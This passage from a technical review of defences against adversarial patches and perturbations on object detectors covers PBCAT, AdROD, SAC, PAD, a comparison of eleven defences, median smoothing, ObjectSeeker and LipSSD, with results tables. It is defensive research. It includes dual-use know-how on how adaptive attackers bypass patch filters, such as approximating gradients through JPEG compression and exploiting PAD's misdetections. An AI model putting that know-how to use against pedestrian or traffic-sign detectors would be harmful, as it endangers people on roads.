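3. It changes the pixels in those parts by up to 64/255, or 32/255 for FCOS, and adds a perturbation of at most 4/255 to the whole image.
4. It updates the perturbations and the weights together, as in FreeAT, starting from a robust backbone.

For FCOS, the side of the square is a fifth of the box's diagonal. On a 100 by 100 pixel object this gives a square 28 pixels wide, and the parts that PBCAT keeps cover about 4% of the box.

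Li and colleagues trained on COCO and tested mainly on people. AdvPatch is the patch attack of Thys and colleagues, applied to the Inria photographs. AdvTexture and AdvCaT are patterns for whole outfits, which Li and colleagues rendered on a three-dimensional person in front of photographs. These are the FCOS scores at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
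| Ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Whole-image perturbations | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the 58.0 under AdvPatch is 28.1 points better than whole-image training. Most of that difference arises because whole-image training made FCOS much worse against this patch, and the gain over no defence is only 4.1 points. The results for clothing are more convincing. AdvTexture made an undefended FCOS useless, but FCOS trained with PBCAT scored 55.1, even though the training images contained no adversarial clothing.

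In an experiment on Faster R-CNN, training only on small square patches did not help against AdvPatch. The model scored 35.4, slightly below the undefended model's 37.3. Training on whole-image perturbations without patches reached 56.1, and combining patches with faint whole-image perturbations reached 72.8. Using gradients to choose which parts of the image to perturb raised the score further, to 77.6.

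Li and colleagues optimised every patch and texture in these tests against the defended model with full gradients, so the attacks were adapted to the defence. They don't report how much accuracy FCOS lost on clean images. Faster R-CNN fell only from 96.2 to 95.4 on the clean Inria photographs, but finding a pedestrian in those photographs is easy. The whole-image method that PBCAT builds on had lowered Faster R-CNN's clean accuracy by 13 points across the 80 classes of COCO, so PBCAT may cause a similar loss that the Inria test can't reveal. Training FCOS with PBCAT took 38 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 26 for whole-image training.

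### Random detectors as an alternative

All of these methods depend on choosing the right attacks for training. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid that choice with *AdROD*, a defence for YOLOv5s that trains only on clean images. AdROD generates new detectors while the car is driving, so an attacker designing a patch can't know which weights the detector will use.

A second network, a hypernetwork, turns a random vector into small changes to YOLO's weights. For a layer with weights Θ, the new weights are Θ + BA, where B has only 4 columns and A has only 4 rows, a size chosen by Wu and colleagues. For a layer with 256 by 1,152 weights, B and A contain 5,632 values in total, compared with 294,912 for a full matrix of changes. The same random vector also sets the order for shuffling the pixels within each 4 by 4 block of the image, and each generated detector learns to detect objects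 in images shuffled in its own order.

Ten such detectors process each frame. If a patch hides a stop sign from only some of them, their objectness scores differ. AdROD keeps confident detections, plus the ten uncertain ones whose scores differ most across detectors, and merges them with the original YOLO's output.

Wu and colleagues compared this with a YOLO that had adversarial training on stop-sign patches. The table gives the share of images in which the attack made the detector miss, mislabel or badly misplace the object:

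| Object and patch | No defence | Trained on stop-sign patches | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, SysAdv patch | 72.8% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9% | 48.3% | 20.2% |
| Car, patch in a fixed place | 91.3% | 61.4% | 24.7% |

Adversarial training worked as well as AdROD on stop signs but barely helped with detecting people. PBCAT trained on all 80 COCO classes, and its robustness carried over to unfamiliar clothing patterns, which suggests that the weak result on people isn't inevitable. These results show the danger of training on one class and one kind of patch more than a general limit of adversarial training.

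The two defences reduced clean mAP by similar amounts, from 56.2 to 54.1 with AdROD and to 53.9 with adversarial training. AdROD is much slower, however. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, where YOLOv5s runs at roughly 70 frames per second, running ten detectors per frame reduced the rate to 5.4. At that rate, a car at 40 km/h travels about 2 metres between frames.

An on-demand mode avoids most of the delay. It runs the original YOLO with a tracker and starts the random detectors only when a tracked object suddenly disappears for three frames. This mode ran at 68.7 frames per second in normal operation and averaged 13.9 under attack. In an outdoor test with a printed patch on a stop sign, the attack succeeded in 5.8% of frames against the on-demand mode and 2.5% against the continuous one. In a separate test with a wide-angle camera on a moving vehicle, the rates were 34.5% and 31% respectively, down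 from 76% without a defence. The on-demand defence never starts if the patch hides the sign from the moment it comes into view, because the tracker has not yet picked up the sign and cannot register its disappearance.

The patches in the table came from an attacker who knew only the original YOLO. Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew everything except the random vectors and who optimised the patch over a sample of generated detectors. The best of these attacks raised the success rate on stop signs from 19.5% to 25.7%. When the sample grew from two detectors to ten, the rate fell to between 15.3% and 18.4%, below that of the simple attack. Those patches were also much weaker against the original YOLO, although they had been optimised partly to fool it. An attacker with more knowledge can always use the simple patch, so the lower rate means that the optimisation failed, not that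 the knowledge was useless. A longer or better-designed attack might do considerably more damage, so 25.7% is a minimum for what an adaptive attacker could achieve against AdROD.

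## Input filters, masking and certified bounds

A filter can remove an adversarial patch before the image reaches the detector. The detector needs no retraining, so this also suits people who only have a downloaded model. But an attacker who knows about the filter can design a patch to get past it. Certified defences try to address this by proving a limit on what any attack of a stated kind can do. So far the proofs cover either extremely small changes or a minority of objects, and most require running the detector many times per image.

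### Finding the patch and blacking it out

Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, trained a separate network to find patches pixel by pixel. Their defence, SAC for short, has three steps:

1. The segmenter, a network that outputs one score per pixel, marks every pixel that it scores above 0.5 as part of a patch.
2. Shape completion extends this rough mask to whole squares, in case the segmenter missed part of the patch.
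3. The software paints the masked area black and runs the ordinary detector on the result.

The segmenter was trained first on stored images containing patches made to attack a detector, then on patches optimised to evade the segmenter itself. The second round needs no human labels because the program sets each patch's location. It doesn't involve the detector either, so one segmenter can serve several detectors.

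Shape completion comes with a small guarantee. If the patch is an s by s square, the algorithm covers every s by s square M for which

(pixels where M and the segmenter's mask differ) / s² ≤ γ

If the segmenter mislabels at most γ · s² pixels, where s is the patch's side length in pixels, the true square is among the candidate squares and the mask covers the whole patch. For a 100 by 100 patch and γ = 0.1, that allows 1,000 mislabeled pixels.

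In practice the defender doesn't know s, so SAC tries five sizes from 25 to 125 pixels and raises γ in steps (0.1, 0.37 and so on) until some square qualifies. This search weakens the guarantee. Suppose the segmenter marks only a 75 by 75 block inside a 100 by 100 patch. The 75-pixel square matches that block exactly and qualifies at γ = 0.1, while the correct 100-pixel square needs a γ of about 0.44. The search therefore stops at the smaller square and leaves much of the patch's border visible.

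Liu and colleagues tested SAC on Faster R-CNN with 1,000 COCO images, each with a 100 by 100 patch in a random place. In the last column, the attacker optimised the patch against the filter as well as the detector:

| Defence | mAP, clean | mAP, ordinary patch | mAP, adaptive patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| Spatial smoothing | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 |
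| Local gradient smoothing (LGS) | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

The simple filters look effective only until the attacker accounts for them. JPEG compression rounds numbers, which leaves no useful gradient, but the attacker can run the filter normally and compute the gradient as if the filter had left the image unchanged. This removed nearly all of the benefit.

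SAC's resistance comes mostly from the second round of training, which uses patches made against the segmenter. Against adaptive patches, SAC scored 18.7 when the segmenter was trained only on stored images and 40.5 after the second round. Shape completion raised the score to 44.0. The same segmenter protected SSD, which scored 38.8 with patches of this size, compared with 44.4 on clean images.

### Finding patches without examples

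SAC learned from patches that look like coloured noise, and it often misses patches that look like a dog or a cartoon. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, tried to avoid this by not training on patches at all. PAD relies on two clues that a patch came from somewhere else:

1. It slides a window over the image and measures the mutual information between each window and its neighbours, which is how much the content of one helps to predict the other. A patch should have little in common with its surroundings.
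2. It recompresses the image as a JPEG at several quality settings. A region with a different compression history changes by a different amount.
3. It averages the two resulting heat maps, keeps the hottest fifth of the pixels and removes isolated specks.
4. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation network, divides the image into regions. PAD blacks out each region that is more than half hot.

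PAD's published formulas set the heat equal to the mutual information, so a patch should have low heat, yet PAD keeps the hottest pixels. Either the formulas omit an inversion, or the map responds mainly to dense texture, which also raises the mutual information estimate.

On the Inria photographs, with YOLOv3 as the detector, PAD did better than SAC against every printable or natural-looking patch. These are some of the mAP scores:

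| Patch | No defence | SAC | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Objectness patch of Thys and colleagues | 44.1 | 79.4 | 85.8 |
| Natural-looking patch P1 | 51.5 | 56.0 | 78.0 |
| Natural-looking patch P2 | 42.4 | 72.9 | 87.4 |
| Natural-looking patch P6 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 86.1 |

The results on YOLOv5s varied more. P1 lowered the model's score to 36.0, and PAD raised it only to 42.0. The attacker in these tests had optimised the patches against detectors, not against PAD.

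The compression clue probably inflates PAD's results in digital tests, which paste the patch into a finished photograph. When a camera photographs a printed patch, it compresses the patch and the background together. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that the clue is weaker in physical attacks, where mutual information matters more.

PAD also performs poorly on high-resolution street scenes. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* reports that PAD often detected only a small part of the patch, or flagged buildings behind pedestrians as patches. On KITTI, the attack's success rate rose from 38% without PAD to 51% with it. On BDD100K, it fell from 60% to 57%.

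### Eleven defences on one dataset

Papers on patch defences use different patches and detectors, which makes their results hard to compare. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, built a common test. With full access to the detectors' weights, they used 13 attack methods on 11 detectors to make 94 patches, then applied them to photographs from Inria and COCO, for 94,000 images in total.

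The table gives AP for people under attacks meant to hide them. "Lowest" is the defence's worst result:

| Defence | What it looks for | YOLOv3, mean | YOLOv3, lowest | All detectors, mean | All detectors, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 28.4 | | 30.7 | |
| NutNet | Areas unlike ordinary images | 85.4 | 81.2 | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | Areas unrelated to their surroundings | 86.7 | 76.9 | 76.1 | 41.0 |
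| NAPGuard | Patches, with a trained detector | 88.5 | 82.6 | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | Abrupt changes in pixel values | 85.1 | 61.7 | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Ad-YOLO | Patches, as an extra object class | 73.8 | 57.4 | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | Patches, pixel by pixel | 72.9 | 48.9 | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | Areas of high entropy | 68.8 | 58.6 | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Z-Mask | Unusually strong internal features | 77.3 | 62.8 | 56.7 | 6.4 |
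| DIFFender | Areas that a diffusion model finds unlikely | 69.2 | 48.7 | 56.2 | 12.0 |

The top three have averages within a point of each other, so the lowest scores are a better reason to prefer NutNet. Speed is another reason, since PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for video.

A defence that outlines patches accurately doesn't necessarily protect the detector best. NAPGuard's outlines were the most accurate, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose outlines were only average. Covering part of a patch may be enough to disable it, and covering too much can hide the person wearing it from the detector.

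Zheng and colleagues conclude that natural-looking patches are the hardest to defend against, because most defences gained little against them. The gains were small partly because these patches do less damage. Under GNAP, a natural-looking patch, undefended detectors averaged 73.5, and PAD raised this to 83.2. The noise-like patch of Thys and colleagues reduced the average to 33.9, and PAD raised it only to 68.4. Even against PAD, an attacker would do better with the noisy patch, unless a person was likely to notice it.

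More varied training data can help a lot, though it helped SAC far more than Ad-YOLO. After retraining on the new dataset, SAC improved from 4.2 to 71.3 against AdvCloak, a patch design that wasn't in the training images. Ad-YOLO, retrained on the same images, improved only from 18.3 to 22.4.

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them from 3, 6 and 9 metres. Defences that did well in digital tests mostly did well in these physical tests too, except for PAD, which fell behind several others because it blacked out people as if they were patches.

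### Attackers who know the filter

When Zheng and colleagues optimised patches against the defences, PAD resisted them fairly well, but the patches easily bypassed SAC. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' own test of SAC, in which an adaptive attack lowered mAP by only one point. They had tested SAC mostly on the kind of noisy square patch it was trained on, so its resistance may not extend to other kinds. The disagreement also shows how much the result of an adaptive test depends on how well the attack is designed.

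I would apply the same doubt to PAD's good result.

Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of SAM, which makes it difficult to compute useful gradients through the filter, and they similarly credit the randomness of DIFFender's diffusion model. Gradients that are hard to compute slow down one kind of attack, but an effective patch may still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made this point about image classifiers in 2018, and the method that defeats JPEG compression comes from the same paper.

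PAD's tendency to misidentify people as patches suggests another attack. A pattern that triggers this error would hide a person as well as one that fools the detector, and it wouldn't need to evade the filter.

There is better reason to expect Jedi and Z-Mask to withstand adaptive attacks. Jedi looks for high entropy and Z-Mask for overly strong internal features. Patches seem to need these properties to work, so a patch that avoids them loses much of its effect. But both defences left detectors with an average AP below 60 against ordinary patches, so an attacker has less reason to adapt.

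### Median smoothing

A certified bound holds against every attack within a stated budget. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) produced the first such bound for object detectors. Its method runs an unmodified detector on many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and takes the median of each output.

Let f(x) be one output, such as the left edge of a box, and let G be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Write h_p(x) for the value that f(x + G) stays below with probability p, so that h_0.5 is the median. For every perturbation δ with an L2 norm below ε,

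h_a(x) ≤ h_0.5(x + δ) ≤ h_b(x), where a = Φ(−ε/σ) and b = Φ(ε/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A small perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy images only slightly, so it can change the probability of any outcome by a limited amount at most.

Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, which gives ε/σ = 1.44, a = 0.075 and b = 0.925. Suppose that, over the noisy copies, the left edge of a box has a median of 100 pixels, a 7.5th percentile of 94 and a 92.5th percentile of 107. Then no perturbation within the budget can move the median below 94 or above 107.

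The method estimates these percentiles from a finite sample, so it adds a safety margin. With 2,000 copies, it uses roughly the 100th and 1,900th sorted values instead of the 150th and 1,850th, so that each bound holds with 99.999% confidence.

An average would give a much weaker bound, because a few extreme values can move it far. If an edge can lie anywhere from 0 to 416 and its mean is 208, the corresponding bound for the mean runs from 31 to 385, even if every noisy copy gives exactly 208.

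To certify a whole box, the method combines the bounds on its four edges and finds the lowest IoU with the real object that those bounds allow. For a 100 by 100 object whose edges can each move 10 pixels either way, the worst case is an 80 by 80 box with an IoU of 0.64, which is above the usual threshold of 0.5. If the edges can move 15 pixels, the lowest IoU is 0.49 and certification fails. The method treats the class label as a fifth number, whose upper and lower bounds must be equal.

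### Lists that change length

The formula needs a fixed set of outputs, but a detector returns a list of varying length. Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes by position and fill the empty places at the end with infinity. Sorting alone isn't enough, because if noise adds a false box at the top of the image, every later box moves down one place and the "left edge of box 2" describes a different object.

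They therefore divide the boxes into bins by class and by position on a 3 by 3 grid, and sort the boxes within each bin. An extra dog detection in one corner then can't affect the bounds for a car elsewhere. If an object disappears in too many noisy copies of the image, a bound becomes infinite and the box gets no certificate.

These are the results on 5,000 COCO images, at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

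| Detector | Clean AP | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, no smoothing | 48.7 | none |
| YOLOv3, sorted by position | 21.5 | 1.2 |
| YOLOv3, sorted and binned | 32.0 | 4.2 |
| YOLOv3, sorted and binned, no denoiser | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, sorted and binned | 29.9 | 1.5 |

All but one of the smoothed versions denoise each noisy copy with a network before detection, because the detector was not trained on such noise. Even the best version loses a third of YOLOv3's clean AP, and its guaranteed AP is 4.2.

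Actual robustness is probably higher than the guarantee, because an adapted DAG attack within the budget lowered recall by only 1.1%. But that attack estimated its gradient from five noisy samples per step, so a stronger attack might have lowered recall further.

Running the detector 2,000 times is the other obstacle. If one pass takes 10 milliseconds, a single image takes 20 seconds.

The budget is also tiny compared with the attacks that researchers actually use. These are the L2 norms of some changes to a 416 by 416 image:

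| Change | L2 norm |
|---|---|
| Largest change that the certificate covers | 0.36 |
| One pixel, from black to white | 1.7 |
| Every pixel value by 8/255, as in TOG | 22.6 |
| A 100 by 100 patch, every value by half the range | 86.6 |

Raising the perturbation budget ε quickly weakens the guarantee. On 500 images with an objectness threshold of 0.8, certified precision fell from 63% at ε = 0.1 to 29% at 0.36 and 16% at 0.5. Certified recall fell from 13.5% to 9.1% and 6.8% at the same budgets.

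### ObjectSeeker: one view without the patch

A patch is limited in area, but its pixels can take any value, so a limit on the norm is of little use against it. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) uses the limit on area by masking parts of the image until the patch is covered.

ObjectSeeker draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out one side and then the other, which gives 120 masked images, and it runs the detector on these and the original. If a line doesn't cross the patch, one of its two masked images hides the patch completely, whatever the patch's shape and position. The detector can often recognise an object from the part that remains visible.

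The masked images produce many partial boxes for the same object. ObjectSeeker deletes a partial box as a duplicate if a box from the original image has the same class and covers more than 60% of it. It then groups the remaining partial boxes and replaces each group with one box that encloses the whole group.

The certificate applies to one labelled object and one set of allowed patches, such as all squares that cover 1% of the image. For every allowed position, there has to be a masked image without any patch pixels in which the detector finds a box m of the right class with

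(0.6 · |m| − |m outside g|) / |g| > T

Here g is the object's true box and the bars stand for areas. If this condition holds, the final output always contains a box of the right class that covers more than a fraction T of the object.

Suppose the patch lies on the left half of a 100 by 100 pixel object, and the detector finds the right half, a 50 by 100 pixel box. The left side of the formula is 0.6 · 5,000 / 10,000 = 0.3, so some box in the output covers more than 30% of the object. The factor of 0.6 allows for an attacker who creates a false box in the original image just large enough to delete the partial box.

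The main results use T = 0, which only promises that a box of the right class overlaps the object somewhere. These are the shares of all objects with a certificate against one square patch covering 1% of the image, using YOLOR, a one-stage detector:

| | PASCAL VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean AP without the defence | 94.3 | 70.3 |
| Clean AP with ObjectSeeker | 92.9 | 69.3 |
| Certified, patch far from the object | 58.9% | 41.5% |
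| Certified, patch close to the object | 46.7% | 28.8% |
| Certified, patch on the object | 18.0% | 15.5% |

The bottom row applies to a person who holds or wears a patch. A 1% square is about 42 pixels wide in a 416-pixel image, enough to completely cover many small objects, which no defence can then detect. Larger patches lower the figures for patches on the object but hardly change the others.

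The certificate leaves out a good deal:

- It doesn't limit false detections. An attacker can add as many as the detector will output.
- It doesn't require a good fit. A box around the entire image would satisfy it.
- It doesn't cover faint perturbations of the whole image, because no mask removes them.
- By default it assumes a single patch. A version for two patches has to try pairs of masks, and certified only 5.1% of objects with patches on them in a test on 200 images.

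Checking the certificate also requires the object's true box, so it can only be done on a labelled test set. When ObjectSeeker runs on a live camera, it cannot determine which objects in view are protected.

ObjectSeeker assumes that an image contains a single patch. When Jing and colleagues put a patch on nearly every visible person, YOLOv3's mAP was 42.3 with ObjectSeeker and 44.1 without a defence. Zheng and colleagues tested with one patch, as ObjectSeeker assumes, and measured 69.2 for ObjectSeeker, 86.6 for PAD and 87.4 for NutNet. The filters without a guarantee protect more people from known patches, but ObjectSeeker can guarantee protection for a smaller number even against patches nobody has tried.

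ObjectSeeker uses 121 detector passes, so it needs much less computation than median smoothing, and the passes can run in parallel. Xiang and colleagues reduced its runtime to 40 milliseconds per image on PASCAL VOC with eight GPUs and other optimisations, but few cars or cameras have that much hardware.

### Building the limit into the network

Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, limit the detector's sensitivity directly. A network g has a Lipschitz constant L if

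‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂

for all images and perturbations. With L = 1, a perturbation of norm 3 can change the outputs by at most 3 in total. The constant of a whole chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, so it's enough to control each layer.

LipSSD is a version of SSD with such limits on its backbone and class scores. It replaces the convolutions with ones that can't enlarge the difference between two inputs, and changes most of the pooling and activation layers to match. It can't reuse an existing model's weights. It takes about twice as long to train as an ordinary SSD, but runs at the same speed once trained.

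The part that predicts the boxes has no such limit, because it's unclear how well a constrained network can predict coordinates. Lébé and colleagues therefore don't present LipSSD as a certified detector. These are mAP scores under attacks that used each model's own weights:

| Dataset and L2 budget | Model | Clean | Classification attack | TOG, vanishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, ε = 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
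| | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 37.4 |
| KITTI, ε = 1 | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 32.7 |
| | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 75.9 |
| LARD (runways), ε = 1 | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 16.0 |
| | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 47.7 |

On KITTI, LipSSD loses 3 points of clean mAP but keeps most of the rest under attack. The attack budget is very small, about a seventh of a brightness step per pixel value if spread evenly over a 1,024 by 1,024 image. But at three times that budget, LipSSD still scored 64.9 under the vanishing attack, while SSD scored 1.6. The loss of 22 clean points on PASCAL VOC is much harder to accept, though it may come partly from training without a pretrained backbone.

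The method also combines well with adversarial training. On PASCAL VOC at ε = 5, an ordinary SSD trained with Zhang and Wang's approach scored 38.4 under TOG's mislabelling attack, while a looser variant of LipSSD trained the same way scored 53.7. The ordinary SSD was still slightly better against the two attacks used in training.

The closest thing to a full certificate for YOLO itself is a runway detector that Nirala and Sarkar presented in 2025. Lébé and colleagues describe it as a modified YOLOv2, trained and certified with interval bound propagation on 128 by 128 crops of runway images. Interval bound propagation gives every pixel a range instead of a single value and carries the ranges through the network. For example, if a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2a − b lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The final ranges hold for every perturbation within an L-infinity budget,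 the kind that most whole-image attacks use.

The ranges tend to widen with each layer, so the network has to be trained to keep them narrow. A small crop from a runway dataset is also a much easier case than a street with dozens of objects. Lébé and colleagues consider this kind of formal verification still unusable for large detectors and datasets.

### Guarantees against the known attacks

The two certificates for general-purpose detectors cover different attacks, and neither covers much of what researchers have done to YOLOv3:

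| Attack | Median smoothing (L2 norm up to 0.36) | ObjectSeeker (one patch) |
|---|---|---|
| TOG at 8/255 | Budget about 60 times too small | Not covered |
| One patch beside an object | Budget too small | Covered for certified objects |
| A patch on every person | Budget too small | Not covered by default |
| False boxes | Counted in certified precision, within the budget | Not covered |
| Shifted or resized boxes | IoU of at least 0.5, within the budget | Only some overlap |
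| Wrong labels | Covered within the budget | A correctly labelled box remains, perhaps beside a wrong one |
| Slowdown through NMS | Not covered | Not covered |

Median smoothing and ObjectSeeker may make attacks on running time worse, because both run the complete detector, including NMS, many times. An attack that slows NMS could therefore slow every run. Median smoothing's random noise might disrupt the perturbation, and ObjectSeeker's masks remove part of it, but neither certificate guarantees that this will prevent the slowdown. Capping the number of boxes entering NMS would limit the delay in each run, but might discard the partial boxes that ObjectSeeker depends on.
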